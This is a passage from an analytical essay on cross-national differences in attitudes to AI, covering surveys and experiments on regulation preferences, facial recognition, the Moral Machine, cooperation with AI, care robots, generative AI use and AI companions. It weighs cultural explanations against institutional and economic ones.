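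The wider pattern of worry doesn't fit well either. Across the six of the ten countries that also appear in Pew's survey, uncertainty avoidance has a weak positive correlation (about 0.25) with the share of people who are mainly concerned. Adding the United States, Japan and South Korea makes the correlation weakly negative (about −0.29). Neither number means much with so few countries, but a strong and general effect of uncertainty avoidance should be easier to find.

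### Objections to national culture scores

The best-known critic of Hofstede's scores, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney, argued in 2002 that IBM employees could not stand for whole nations and that some samples were tiny. Hofstede's two surveys in Pakistan, for instance, had 37 and 70 respondents. Hofstede replied that the employees made a good comparison because they did similar jobs for the same company, so nationality was the main difference between them. He only needed IBM's Japanese staff to differ from its American staff in the way that Japanese people in general differ from Americans. That is a reasonable defence, but it assumes that IBM attracted the same sort of person everywhere. A job at an American multinational around 1970 may have been a more unusual choice in Tokyo than in New York.

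Critics also question what the scores measure. Hofstede built uncertainty avoidance from three questions, none about technology. They covered stress at work, whether employees should ever break company rules, and how long people expected to stay with the company. A later project, GLOBE, measured uncertainty avoidance by surveying managers in about 60 societies. Its scores for how societies actually behave are negatively correlated with Hofstede's, and Denmark and Sweden, near the bottom of his scale, are near the top of GLOBE's. Hofstede's defenders say he measured anxiety while GLOBE measured orderliness. They may be right, but then researchers have to say in advance which of the two should affect opinions about AI. Wilczek and colleagues might have got the opposite result with the other index.

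Another common error is to draw conclusions about individuals from national averages, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950. In the 1930 American census, states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had settled in states where literacy was high. Similarly, even if people in individualist countries did worry more about AI on average, the most worried Americans might still be the least individualist ones.

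Hofstede accepted this point and warned readers not to use his scores to describe individuals. People who use the scores can reasonably reply that countries are the right thing to compare when the question is why countries adopt different policies. A government responds to the balance of opinion across its population, and a national average may describe that balance well enough. This reply works for Kiss and Rosa-García, whose data and conclusions are both about countries, but less well for Wilczek and colleagues, who use a national score to explain what individual people fear.

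Differences within countries are also much larger than most writing about national culture implies. In 2005, the management researchers Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang reexamined Hofstede's work and calculated that nationality accounted for only about 2 to 4% of the variation in individual answers. Small differences between averages can still matter, since a shift of a few points can decide an election. Researchers could test culture's role directly by asking the same people about their values, their trust in government, their job security and the AI risks they fear most. Culture would be a good explanation if the gap between Americans and Japanese shrank among people with similar values, but the labour market would be a better one if the gap shrank among people with equally secure jobs.

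## Experiments on how people treat AI and want it regulated

Surveys mostly let people say they are worried about everything at once. In an experiment, researchers can make people choose between two things they want, or pair them with an AI system and record what they do when money is at stake. Political scientists and psychologists have tried both approaches in several countries.

Experiments on what rules people want for AI bear directly on safety priorities. Other experiments test whether people cheat an AI system or would like to feel close to one. How people relate to AI could affect which risks a society puts first, but none of the experiments below tests whether it does.

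### Safety or innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. They used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers have long used to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Respondents see two invented options that differ in several features at once, and pick one. A computer assigns the features at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature raises the chance that people choose an option. A typical pair looked like this:

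| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where the rules apply | National level | International level |

Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A single choice can't show whether someone cares about safety, trusts the government or dislikes international rules. But the proposals combined features at random, so over about 128,000 pairs the other differences balance out and the effect of each feature can be estimated.

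A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. This effect was roughly four times that of either of the other two features, and it hardly varied between the workplace, policing and warfare. The figure understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. The results imply that in the other pairs, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

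The table gives each country's preferences in percentage points. The last column applies the same correction to the preference for safety.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over tech firms | International over national rules | Implied % choosing safety when purposes differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22 | +5 | +3 | 69 |
| Germany | +21 | +6 | +4 | 68 |
| United States | +17 | +3 | 0* | 65 |
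| South Africa | +14 | −3* | +7 | 62 |
| Brazil | +9 | −3 | +5 | 58 |
| India | +3* | +2* | +5 | 53 |
| China | +1* | +10 | −4 | 51 |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Chinese respondents were almost evenly split between safety and innovation (p = 0.072), but they agreed more strongly than any other group that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale. People can evidently want a technology regulated without putting safety ahead of innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

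Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Chinese and Indian respondents care more about growth because their countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of development. The stage of development would have to be the main reason, since the United States also has a large AI sector and its public still puts safety first. They also suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less supportive of international rules because those rules could make their countries lose an advantage. If so, market competition would be shaping public opinion. This explanation is plausible, but seven countries are too few to test it.

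Americans prefer safety almost as strongly as Germans do, and they also prefer government rules to self-regulation. Among American respondents, the statistical model predicts that a proposal for international safety rules made by governments would win about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for national rules made by technology firms to promote innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg consider the second combination closest to actual American policy. If ordinary people's values decided policy, American and European law should look much more alike.

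Perhaps the values of influential people matter more than those of the wider public. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of these advantages. But this comparison pools the seven countries, and high earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, compared with 13% of the American one. Part of the apparent gap between elites and everyone else may therefore be a gap between countries.

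The experiment also gives little support to the cultural theory of risk, at least within countries. Lundgren and Tallberg measured left–right ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for people. These questions partly overlap with Kahan's worldview scales, but ideology made no clear difference to which proposals people chose. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally had a stronger preference for safety. A cultural theorist would reply that worldviews act earlier, by shaping how risky AI seems. But people on the right were slightly more likely to call AI a risk (a correlation of 0.10), whereas the theory expects individualists to dismiss the dangers of industry. The correlation is weak and again pools all seven countries, so a proper test would need better questions about worldviews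 and a separate analysis for each country.

The wording may have helped safety win. "People's safety against AI harms" is hard to oppose, and regulation meant to promote innovation may seem odd to some respondents. In Ipsos's poll for Google, most Americans put scientific progress ahead of regulation to protect industries. Both results can be true, because people may like regulation that protects them but dislike regulation that protects companies.

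"AI harms" could also mean almost anything. The experiment compares safety with innovation, so it doesn't show whether people would deal with cyberattacks before discrimination. Researchers could find out by replacing the single safety option with a list of specific harms. They would also need to add Japan and South Korea, which Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey. Japanese people may answer differently from Germans or Americans, since they were much more willing than Americans to put progress first in the Google poll.

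### Cameras that recognise faces

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, asked about a much more specific danger. They described three systems of traffic surveillance to people in China, Europe and the United States:

- ordinary cameras, with human operators watching the footage
- AI cameras, where software spots accidents and offences and identifies the vehicles and pedestrians involved
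- AI cameras with public shaming, where facial recognition identifies offenders and a roadside screen shows their photos, names and ID details

Every respondent rated all three systems on seven-point scales. The researchers received 720 responses, removed those that were unfinished, suspiciously fast or from other regions, and analysed the remaining 601. The averages below are adjusted for age and gender.

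| Average rating (1 to 7) | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance: ordinary cameras | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Acceptance: AI cameras | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Acceptance: AI with public shaming | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Perceived risk: ordinary cameras | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Perceived risk: AI cameras | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Perceived risk: AI with public shaming | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Chinese, European and American respondents found ordinary cameras equally acceptable and equally risky, but they disagreed about AI cameras. This fits poorly with the common explanation that collectivist societies accept surveillance as a public good while individualist societies defend their privacy. Such a difference in values should affect attitudes to ordinary cameras too, since they also record everybody.

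Wang and colleagues offer familiarity as another explanation. Drivers everywhere have lived with traffic cameras for decades, while AI is a bigger part of payments and policing in China than in the West. Some Chinese cities have used roadside screens to shame jaywalkers. The researchers did not measure exposure, so this explanation remains a guess. It is important because it would mean that Chinese policy produced the public's tolerance, rather than the public's values producing the policy.

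Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise something their government does. Their ratings barely changed from one system to the next, which could mean real indifference or cautious answers. But they rated public shaming as riskier than ordinary cameras and less acceptable than AI cameras without shaming, so they were not simply approving of everything.

Europeans and Americans gave nearly the same answers, as Germans and Americans did in the conjoint experiment. Yet the EU's AI Act tightly restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. Two experiments with different methods therefore suggest that Europe and the United States differ much more in law than in public opinion. Institutions and company influence are more likely than public opinion to explain the legal difference.

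The study's methods weaken this conclusion somewhat. Wang and colleagues recruited people partly by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know, so their respondents may not represent any of the three regions. They also treated Europe as a single region. And because the shaming system combined facial recognition, disclosure of personal details and public display, we can't tell which feature respondents disliked.

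### The Moral Machine

The most famous experiment on culture and AI is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should hit. The groups differed in age, sex, number, social status and other characteristics, and in whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers published their results in *Nature* in 2018, after collecting about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

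People almost everywhere tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. The researchers sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. People in more individualist countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, and the researchers linked this to the value that individualist cultures place on each person.

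Critics objected to the sample and to the question. The visitors had chosen to play an online game about killing pedestrians, and most were young, male and college-educated. This seriously weakens comparisons between countries, because a young graduate with internet access is more typical of some populations than of others. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in 2020 that the game had also created some of the preferences it recorded, because players could not say that a car should ignore people's age or sex. When Bigman and Gray offered people that option, most of them took it. Engineers added that a real car would almost never know so much about the people in front of it, and that improving its brakes would save more lives than improving how it makes ethical choices.

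Even a perfect version of the experiment would reveal little about which AI risks people put first. Participants judge how a car should distribute harm in an accident, and a person can have firm views on that while thinking that such accidents are the least serious of AI's dangers.

In 2017, before the results came out, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry ruled that self-driving cars must not choose between victims by age, sex or physical condition. The commission, made up of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, did not put the question to a public vote. German players, like most others, went on to spare the young, so the institution's rule differed from popular preference. The commission's approach fits Jasanoff's description of how Germans establish what a society should believe.

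### Cheating a machine

People's stated views about AI may not match how they behave towards it. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour with real money. They recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study that used the same two games. Each person played one game once, with either another human or an AI system.

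In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player, who either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting if the other cooperates. A player who expects the other to defect also does better by defecting, which earns 30 points instead of none.

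The AI system cooperated as often as human players in the same role had. The researchers told participants that it was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do.

| % who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with AI | US, with a human | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust game, second player | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

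The second player's choice in the Trust game is the clearest test, because that player already knows the other has cooperated, so selfishness can't be a precaution against betrayal. Three-quarters of Americans rewarded a cooperative human, but only a third rewarded a cooperative AI system. In Japan, the share was 10 points lower for AI systems than for humans. The researchers call the American behaviour "algorithm exploitation". Low expectations explain little of it, because 83% of Americans in this role had predicted that the AI system would cooperate.

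Karpus and colleagues conclude that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan, but their data are too weak to show this. Although the 10-point drop was not statistically significant, the study was too small to rule out an effect. They calculate that, for both games combined, they had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they observed. The evidence that Japanese people exploit AI less than Americans do is much better, though it comes mainly from the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was in the same direction but not significant.

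The researchers then asked players how they felt, on a scale from 0 to 6. Japanese players who had exploited the AI system reported an average guilt of 2.5, and Americans 0.7. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5), while Japanese players felt about the same in both cases. Guilt may restrain Japanese players, but the evidence is only a correlation. Players were also asked after they had made their choice, and only those who had exploited someone could report guilt about it. The players most prone to guilt may have cooperated, which would leave them out of the comparison.

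Other features of the design make it hard to attribute the difference to culture. The Japanese games ran from June to August 2021, and the American data came from the earlier study, so anything that changed in between could look like a national difference. All the data predate ChatGPT, and people who now talk to AI every day may treat it differently. The researchers use "culture" to mean only country of residence, and they acknowledge that language, economics or politics could explain the difference. The stakes were also tiny, since a Japanese player who chose the selfish outcome in the Trust game gained only an extra 60 yen, or about 50 cents.

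Evidence is mixed for the popular explanation that Buddhism and Japan's animist traditions, in which objects can have souls, make Japanese people kinder to machines. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel emotions, but also a review of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan and South Korea view robots less positively than Westerners do. In an experiment reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), giving an AI system more humanlike features raised trust among Brazilians and lowered it among Japanese participants. That drop would be surprising if Japanese people were simply more comfortable with machines that seem alive.

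These games matter very little for AI safety priorities. Someone who would never cheat a machine may still fear that criminals will use one to attack a hospital. Believing that robots have feelings could push opinion in either direction, because it might lead a person to trust machines as partners or to worry more about what they want. Karpus and colleagues make a more modest prediction, that driverless taxis could catch on in Tokyo before New York because Japanese road users would be less likely to bully them. Even there, licensing rules and companies' choice of cities could easily matter more than how road users treat the taxis.

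### Control and connection

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) come closer to a question about safety in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, because they asked how much control people want over AI. They used short scenarios and a questionnaire to test a psychological theory rather than simply compare opinions.

In this theory, people with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate from others and from their surroundings, act on their own goals, and treat the environment as something to change. People with an interdependent model see themselves as part of a web of relationships, and adjust to other people and to circumstances. Earlier research associates the independent model with European Americans, the interdependent model with Chinese people, and a mixture of the two with African Americans. Ge and colleagues reasoned that people with an independent model would want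 to control AI, and those with an interdependent model would want to feel connected to it.

A pilot study checked the starting assumption by asking participants to choose among seven pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows of different sizes showing which should influence the other. Chinese participants were more likely to want the environment to influence the person.

In the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people each read about one of six imaginary future AI systems, such as one that manages a home or protects wildlife. They rated the importance of control and of connection from 1 to 5. They also made nine choices between a passive and a more active AI, for example between one without emotions and one with them. The last column of the table gives eta-squared, the share of the total variation in people's answers that is associated with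 their group.

| Measure | European American | African American | Chinese | Eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.05 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 0.17 |
| Choices for the more active AI (%) | 24 | 36 | 68 | 0.33 |

The groups differ least on control, the measure most relevant to safety, where group membership accounts for only 5% of the variation in answers. Chinese participants averaged 3.72, well above the middle of the scale, so on the whole they also wanted control over AI. They wanted connection with it as well, which most European Americans did not.

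The gap is wider for the choices about active AI. In this study, 76% of Chinese participants wanted an AI with autonomy, compared with 28% of European Americans. About half of the Chinese participants preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, compared with a fifth of European Americans. The scenarios described helpful systems and asked about an ideal future, so participants may have imagined an autonomous AI that always behaves well. Their answers therefore may not reflect different attitudes to losing control of AI. The same people might be quite strict about a system that had already disobeyed its operators.

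African Americans and European Americans live under the same federal government and can use the same AI products, yet African Americans cared more about connection and were more open to active AI. National institutions can't explain that difference. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much control over AI they wanted. So the evidence that culture affects how people want to relate to AI is stronger than the evidence that it affects how much they want to control it.

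Ge and colleagues measured models of the self in the pilot study and wishes about AI in the main study, with different participants. Their data therefore can't show whether the central link in their theory holds for individuals, with the people who have the most interdependent selves being the ones who want connection. The study is open to the same ecological fallacy as research with Hofstede's scores.

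Other differences between the samples could also have produced the result. The Chinese participants were younger than the European Americans, reported higher positions on the income scale, and were 70% male. The group differences remained after the researchers adjusted for these factors and for familiarity with AI. But they did not measure tolerance of ambiguity or fear of losing one's job, which they name as possible influences. Tolerance of ambiguity is an obvious rival explanation because China scores lower than the United States on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scale, so his older theory would also predict a relaxed attitude to unpredictable AI. Ge and colleagues had no Japanese participants, who could have helped separate the two theories because Japan is supposedly interdependent but scores very high on uncertainty avoidance.

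Later work supports part of their argument. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* reports two studies by Dunigan Folk and colleagues, with 1,659 participants in total. The researchers asked how much people would enjoy talking to a chatbot and how they would feel if someone else formed a social bond with one. One study compared students of East Asian and European descent in Canada, and the other included adults in China, Japan and the United States. In both, East Asian participants were more open to chatbot companionship. The Canadian comparison, like the one between African and European Americans, makes national institutions an unlikely cause. But Folk and colleagues did not repeat the questions about control, so their results cannot confirm that part of Ge and colleagues' theory.

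Translation complicates all of these comparisons, but people can mean different things by the same word even when they all write in English. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 English descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, but some people meant that AI should cite its sources, others that it should follow experts, and a few that it should voice unpopular opinions. Some respondents wanted strong guardrails that others regarded as censorship. "Control" and "safety" are at least as vague. When Chinese and American participants rate the importance of controlling AI differently, they may disagree about how much control people need, or they may be picturing different kinds of control, such as an off switch and constant supervision.

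## What different societies use AI for

Daily use of AI provides a separate check on cultural explanations, because surveys and experiments mostly record opinions. But use also depends on what companies sell, what employers teach and what governments pay for. Writers often give cultural explanations for three uses: care robots in Japan, AI companions in East Asia and public surveillance in China. If values are the main cause, use should be highest where the supposed values are strongest, and it should change little within a few years.

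### Do Japanese people love robots?

A popular explanation is that Japanese people welcome robots because of their religions. In Shinto, spirits can inhabit trees, rocks and even old tools, and some schools of Japanese Buddhism teach that things without minds have Buddha-nature, the capacity for enlightenment. The roboticist Masahiro Mori applied that idea to machines in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974). In a 2018 essay for *Wired*, the entrepreneur Joi Ito contrasted this outlook with the Judeo-Christian view that humans are special, which he thought made Westerners more likely to fear robots. Buddhist priests have held funerals for Sony's robot dogs, and an android gives sermons at a temple in Kyoto.

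These examples involve only a few priests and pet owners, and larger comparisons mostly go against the claim. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries, with 14 questions about negative attitudes to robots. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of the robot dog, so the results are not national averages.

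Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university in 2009, using tests of how quickly people associate one idea with another. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant ideas more with humans than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with humans. The review of 50 studies that Karpus and colleagues cite also found no special warmth toward robots in Japan.

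The best evidence for the claim comes from surveys about robots in care. In a 2013 Japanese government survey, about 65% of people said they would want to use a care robot if they needed care. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of EU citizens said governments should ban robots from the care of children, elderly people and disabled people. The European question included children and asked about a ban, so the figures are not comparable, but the wording may not explain the whole gap.

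### Robots in Japanese care homes

Few Japanese care workers have used a care robot. A national survey of more than 9,000 care institutions found that only about 10% had introduced one by 2019, and in a 2021 study of 444 people who provided care at home, 2% had experience with one. The anthropologist James Wright cited both figures in a 2023 article for *MIT Technology Review*. He also estimated that the national government had spent well over $300 million developing them by 2018, so a lack of government support can't explain the low use.

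*Robots Won't Save Japan* (Wright, 2023) describes a Japanese care home's trial of three robots. The staff gave up on Hug, a machine for lifting residents, within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and left less time for talking to people. Paro, a furry robotic seal, comforts some people with dementia, but one resident grew so attached to it that they refused to eat or go to bed without it. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements.

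The staff also had to clean, start up and store the robots and repeatedly explain them to residents, according to a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* As Hundt (2024) summarises the story in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, the robots therefore added to the staff's workload and took away some of the most meaningful parts of the job, and the home eventually returned them.

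One care home can't represent a country, and better robots might have stayed in use longer. But the fieldwork shows that people can be willing to try a robot and still stop using it because it doesn't help, which surveys of attitudes miss. The staff's complaints were also not especially Japanese. Religion doesn't predict where robots like these succeed, either. According to Paro's inventor, most local authorities in Denmark, a historically Lutheran country, have adopted the seal.

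### Ageing workforces and factory robots

In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a different explanation for why some countries use more industrial robots. They argue that companies automate when middle-aged workers, who do much of the physical work in factories, become scarce. They compared the growth in robots between 1993 and 2014 with how much each country's population aged between 1990 and 2025, using forecasts for the later years. They measured ageing by the change in the ratio of people over 55 to those aged 21 to 55.

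A rise of 10 percentage points in this ratio was associated with 0.9 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about three. Differences in ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries.

Automation might also affect the age of a workforce, for example by making a country less attractive to young immigrants. So Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, before most of the robots existed, and found a similar relationship. In the United States, areas that aged faster were more likely to have companies that install industrial robots. Differences between national cultures, such as the influence of Shinto, can't explain this pattern within one country.

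Figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, also give little support to the religious explanation. In 2023 South Korea had 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, China 470, Germany 429, Japan 419 and the United States 295. Germany, where very few people practise Shinto, had slightly more robots per worker than Japan.

Ageing leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and some of that could be cultural. Ageing also explains Japan's history poorly. Between 2005 and 2015 Japan's workforce aged quickly, but its stock of industrial robots shrank by more than a fifth, partly because manufacturers had moved production abroad. Care homes are another exception, because they are very short of staff but use few robots. A shortage of workers gives employers a reason to automate only if the machine saves work, as a welding robot does but the care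 robot Hug did not.

### Who uses generative AI

Japan uses generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) less than the other three countries in a 2026 government survey, despite its reputation for liking machines. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) published the results in its white paper on information and communications. In January and February 2026, the ministry surveyed online panels of 1,236 people in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries, all aged 15 to 69.

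| % | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have used generative AI | 58.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| Aged 15–19 | 91.7 | 81.7 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| Aged 60–69 | 33.5 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 86.5 |
| Aged 20–69 | 52.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 93.1 |
| Aged 20 and over, previous year's survey | 26.7 | 68.8 | 59.2 | 81.2 |
| **Why non-users don't use text AI** | | | | |
| No need for it | 42.4 | 47.7 | 50.9 | 24.7 |
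| Don't know how | 38.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 32.9 |
| Worried about leaks, security or safety | 10.4 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 20.5 |
| Can't change culture or habits | 2.7 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 15.1 |

Values don't convincingly explain low use of generative AI in Japan. The share of Japanese adults who had used it nearly doubled in a year, much faster than national values change. Japanese teenagers were also more likely to have used it than American teenagers, although the ministry surveyed only 206 Japanese and 104 American teenagers. Japanese non-users were about half as likely as American non-users to mention leaks, security or safety.

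A cultural theorist could object that people rarely recognise their own habits as culture, and that those who say they have "no need for it" may dislike unfamiliar technology. The obvious cultural explanation would be Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance, since Japan scores high and has low use, while China scores low and has very high use. But this explanation doesn't fit Germany, which scores higher than the United States even though the same share of people have used generative AI in both countries.

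Workplace practice explains more. Japanese non-users stand out mainly for not knowing how to use AI, and many employers don't teach them. When the ministry surveyed managers, 27.0% in Japan said their company had no organised effort to use generative AI, compared with 1.4% in the United States, 4.9% in Germany and 2.6% in China. Among managers who answered a question about support, only 39.9% in Japan said staff could learn the necessary skills at work, while more than 60% said so in each of the other countries.

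Yet 86.4% of the Japanese managers said their company used generative AI for at least one task, up from 55.2% a year earlier and not far behind the 90.9% in the United States. Many Japanese companies seem to have adopted it and left employees to work out what to do with it. The ministry surveyed only managers at companies that had already begun to digitalise, so the share of all companies using AI is probably lower in every country.

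Supply matters less, at least for individuals, because most Japanese people could use a free chatbot today if they wanted to and knew how. Only 5.0% of Japanese non-users said that text AI was too expensive, and 6.5% said that they lacked the equipment or connection. Japanese non-users were the most likely to say that no service appealed to them, but only 12.9% did, compared with 10.6% in the United States.

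### AI companions

The ministry also asked what generative AI is to people and let them choose several answers.

| Generative AI is like a ... (% of all respondents) | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine or tool | 38.3 | 46.0 | 43.3 | 21.2 |
| Friend | 10.9 | 25.3 | 14.1 | 39.9 |
| Family member | 6.2 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 22.1 |
| Counsellor | 12.9 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 38.1 |
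| Romantic partner | 2.8 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

In experiments by Folk and colleagues, East Asian participants were more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners. China fits that result, but people in Japan are the least likely among the four countries to see AI as a friend, a family member or a romantic partner. Japan's lower use of AI explains only part of this. Even if everyone who called AI a friend had used it, the share of users calling it a friend would be about 19% in Japan and 33% in the United States. Japan's low ranking counts against the idea that animist traditions make people feel close to machines.

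The ministry suggests that AI feels closer to people as they use it more, so Japan may come to resemble the other countries. This is plausible, but Americans are much more likely than Germans to call AI a friend and much less likely to call it a counsellor, even though the same share of both have used generative AI. Translation may partly explain the counsellor gap, because the ordinary German word *Berater* can mean any kind of adviser.

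Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026 (SecurityLab, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, 2026). Eighty-two percent had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

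About 35% of young people in Japan and Italy used AI daily, and almost 40% in Brazil, but only 20% in the United States, Britain and Canada. The Japanese figure is consistent with the high use among Japanese teenagers in the ministry's survey, although Japanese people in their twenties were less likely to have used generative AI (78.2%) than Americans of the same age (91.3%). The American figure is harder to reconcile with the ministry's survey, in which nearly half of American users said they used generative AI almost every day. Samples from online panels can differ widely, so small gaps between countries in either survey mean little.

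Young people's opinions of their AI companions varied even more between countries than their use did. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. Both countries are Western, so a simple division between East and West can't explain the gap. It may reflect which products people use, how well those products work in the local language, or what people expect from a friend. Gallup's researchers warn that people may expect different things from AI friends than from human ones.

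Gallup also found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. But the researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else causes both. People with a companion chatbot usually had human friends too, since 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

A YouGov survey of nearly 10,000 people in six economies also suggests that culture has a modest effect. In Indonesia, 50% thought AI companions could improve personal connection and wellbeing, compared with 34% in Hong Kong, 24% in Japan and 20% in the United States, according to The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds generational split over AI companions*. Buddhism can't explain Indonesia's lead, since the country is mostly Muslim, and Japan was only four points ahead of the United States. Age made a bigger difference. Almost half of young adults expected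 AI romance to make people happier over the next decade, compared with only a quarter of those aged 55 and over, according to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026).

People's opinions of AI are also a poor guide to how they use it. Few Americans think AI companions are good for people, yet 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots, according to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). People may use a product they think is bad for society, as they do with social media.

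### Public surveillance

Governments decide whether to put AI cameras in public places, and the people being filmed rarely have a choice, so the spread of these cameras is weak evidence of what a public values. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the political scientist Steven Feldstein found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. They included 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies, perhaps because rich countries can more easily afford the equipment. The index recorded only whether a country used the technology, not how much its government watched people or what it did with the information.

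Britain fits poorly with the idea that individualist societies resist surveillance. Hofstede gives it an individualism score of 89, almost as high as the American score, yet British police scanned about 4.7 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024. EU law tightly restricts this practice but no longer applies in Britain, so institutions explain the difference between Britain and the EU better than values do.

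Differences within China also suggest a political cause. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues matched records of local unrest with government purchases of facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The authorities' wish to prevent protest can explain why some places bought more than others, while national culture and the central government cannot, because these places share both.

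Public acceptance of facial recognition differs between countries. Genia Kostka and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 people online and reported in 2021 that about two-thirds of Chinese respondents accepted it, compared with about half in Britain and the United States and fewer than 40% in Germany. A common explanation for German caution is that two state institutions, the Gestapo in Nazi Germany and the Stasi in East Germany, left a memory of secret policing that is now part of German culture.

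Acceptance of surveillance in China may depend partly on what the government lets people know. Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao told some Chinese students how the authorities could use the country's social credit systems, which reward and punish behaviour, for political repression. Those students supported the systems less than others did. If Chinese respondents accepted surveillance simply because they put the group before the individual, the information should have made less difference. Familiarity may matter too, as Wang and colleagues suggested for traffic cameras.

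### From use to priorities

A society can come to prioritize the risks it encounters in the AI it uses. Japanese managers most often fear that AI will leak internal information (46.4%). Only 24.7% mention unethical or biased output, compared with 38.5% in the United States, 35.9% in Germany and 45.0% in China. The ministry's survey suggests a practical reason for this difference. Japanese companies use AI mostly for internal work such as minutes and emails, while companies in the other countries more often put it into products for customers, who can complain or sue.

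Safeguards follow the same pattern. Only 26.1% of Japanese managers said experts at their company review AI products and services before launch, compared with 52.5% in the United States, 38.1% in Germany and 59.0% in China. Japanese companies would probably need more of these reviews if they sold more AI to the public, even if Japanese values stayed the same.

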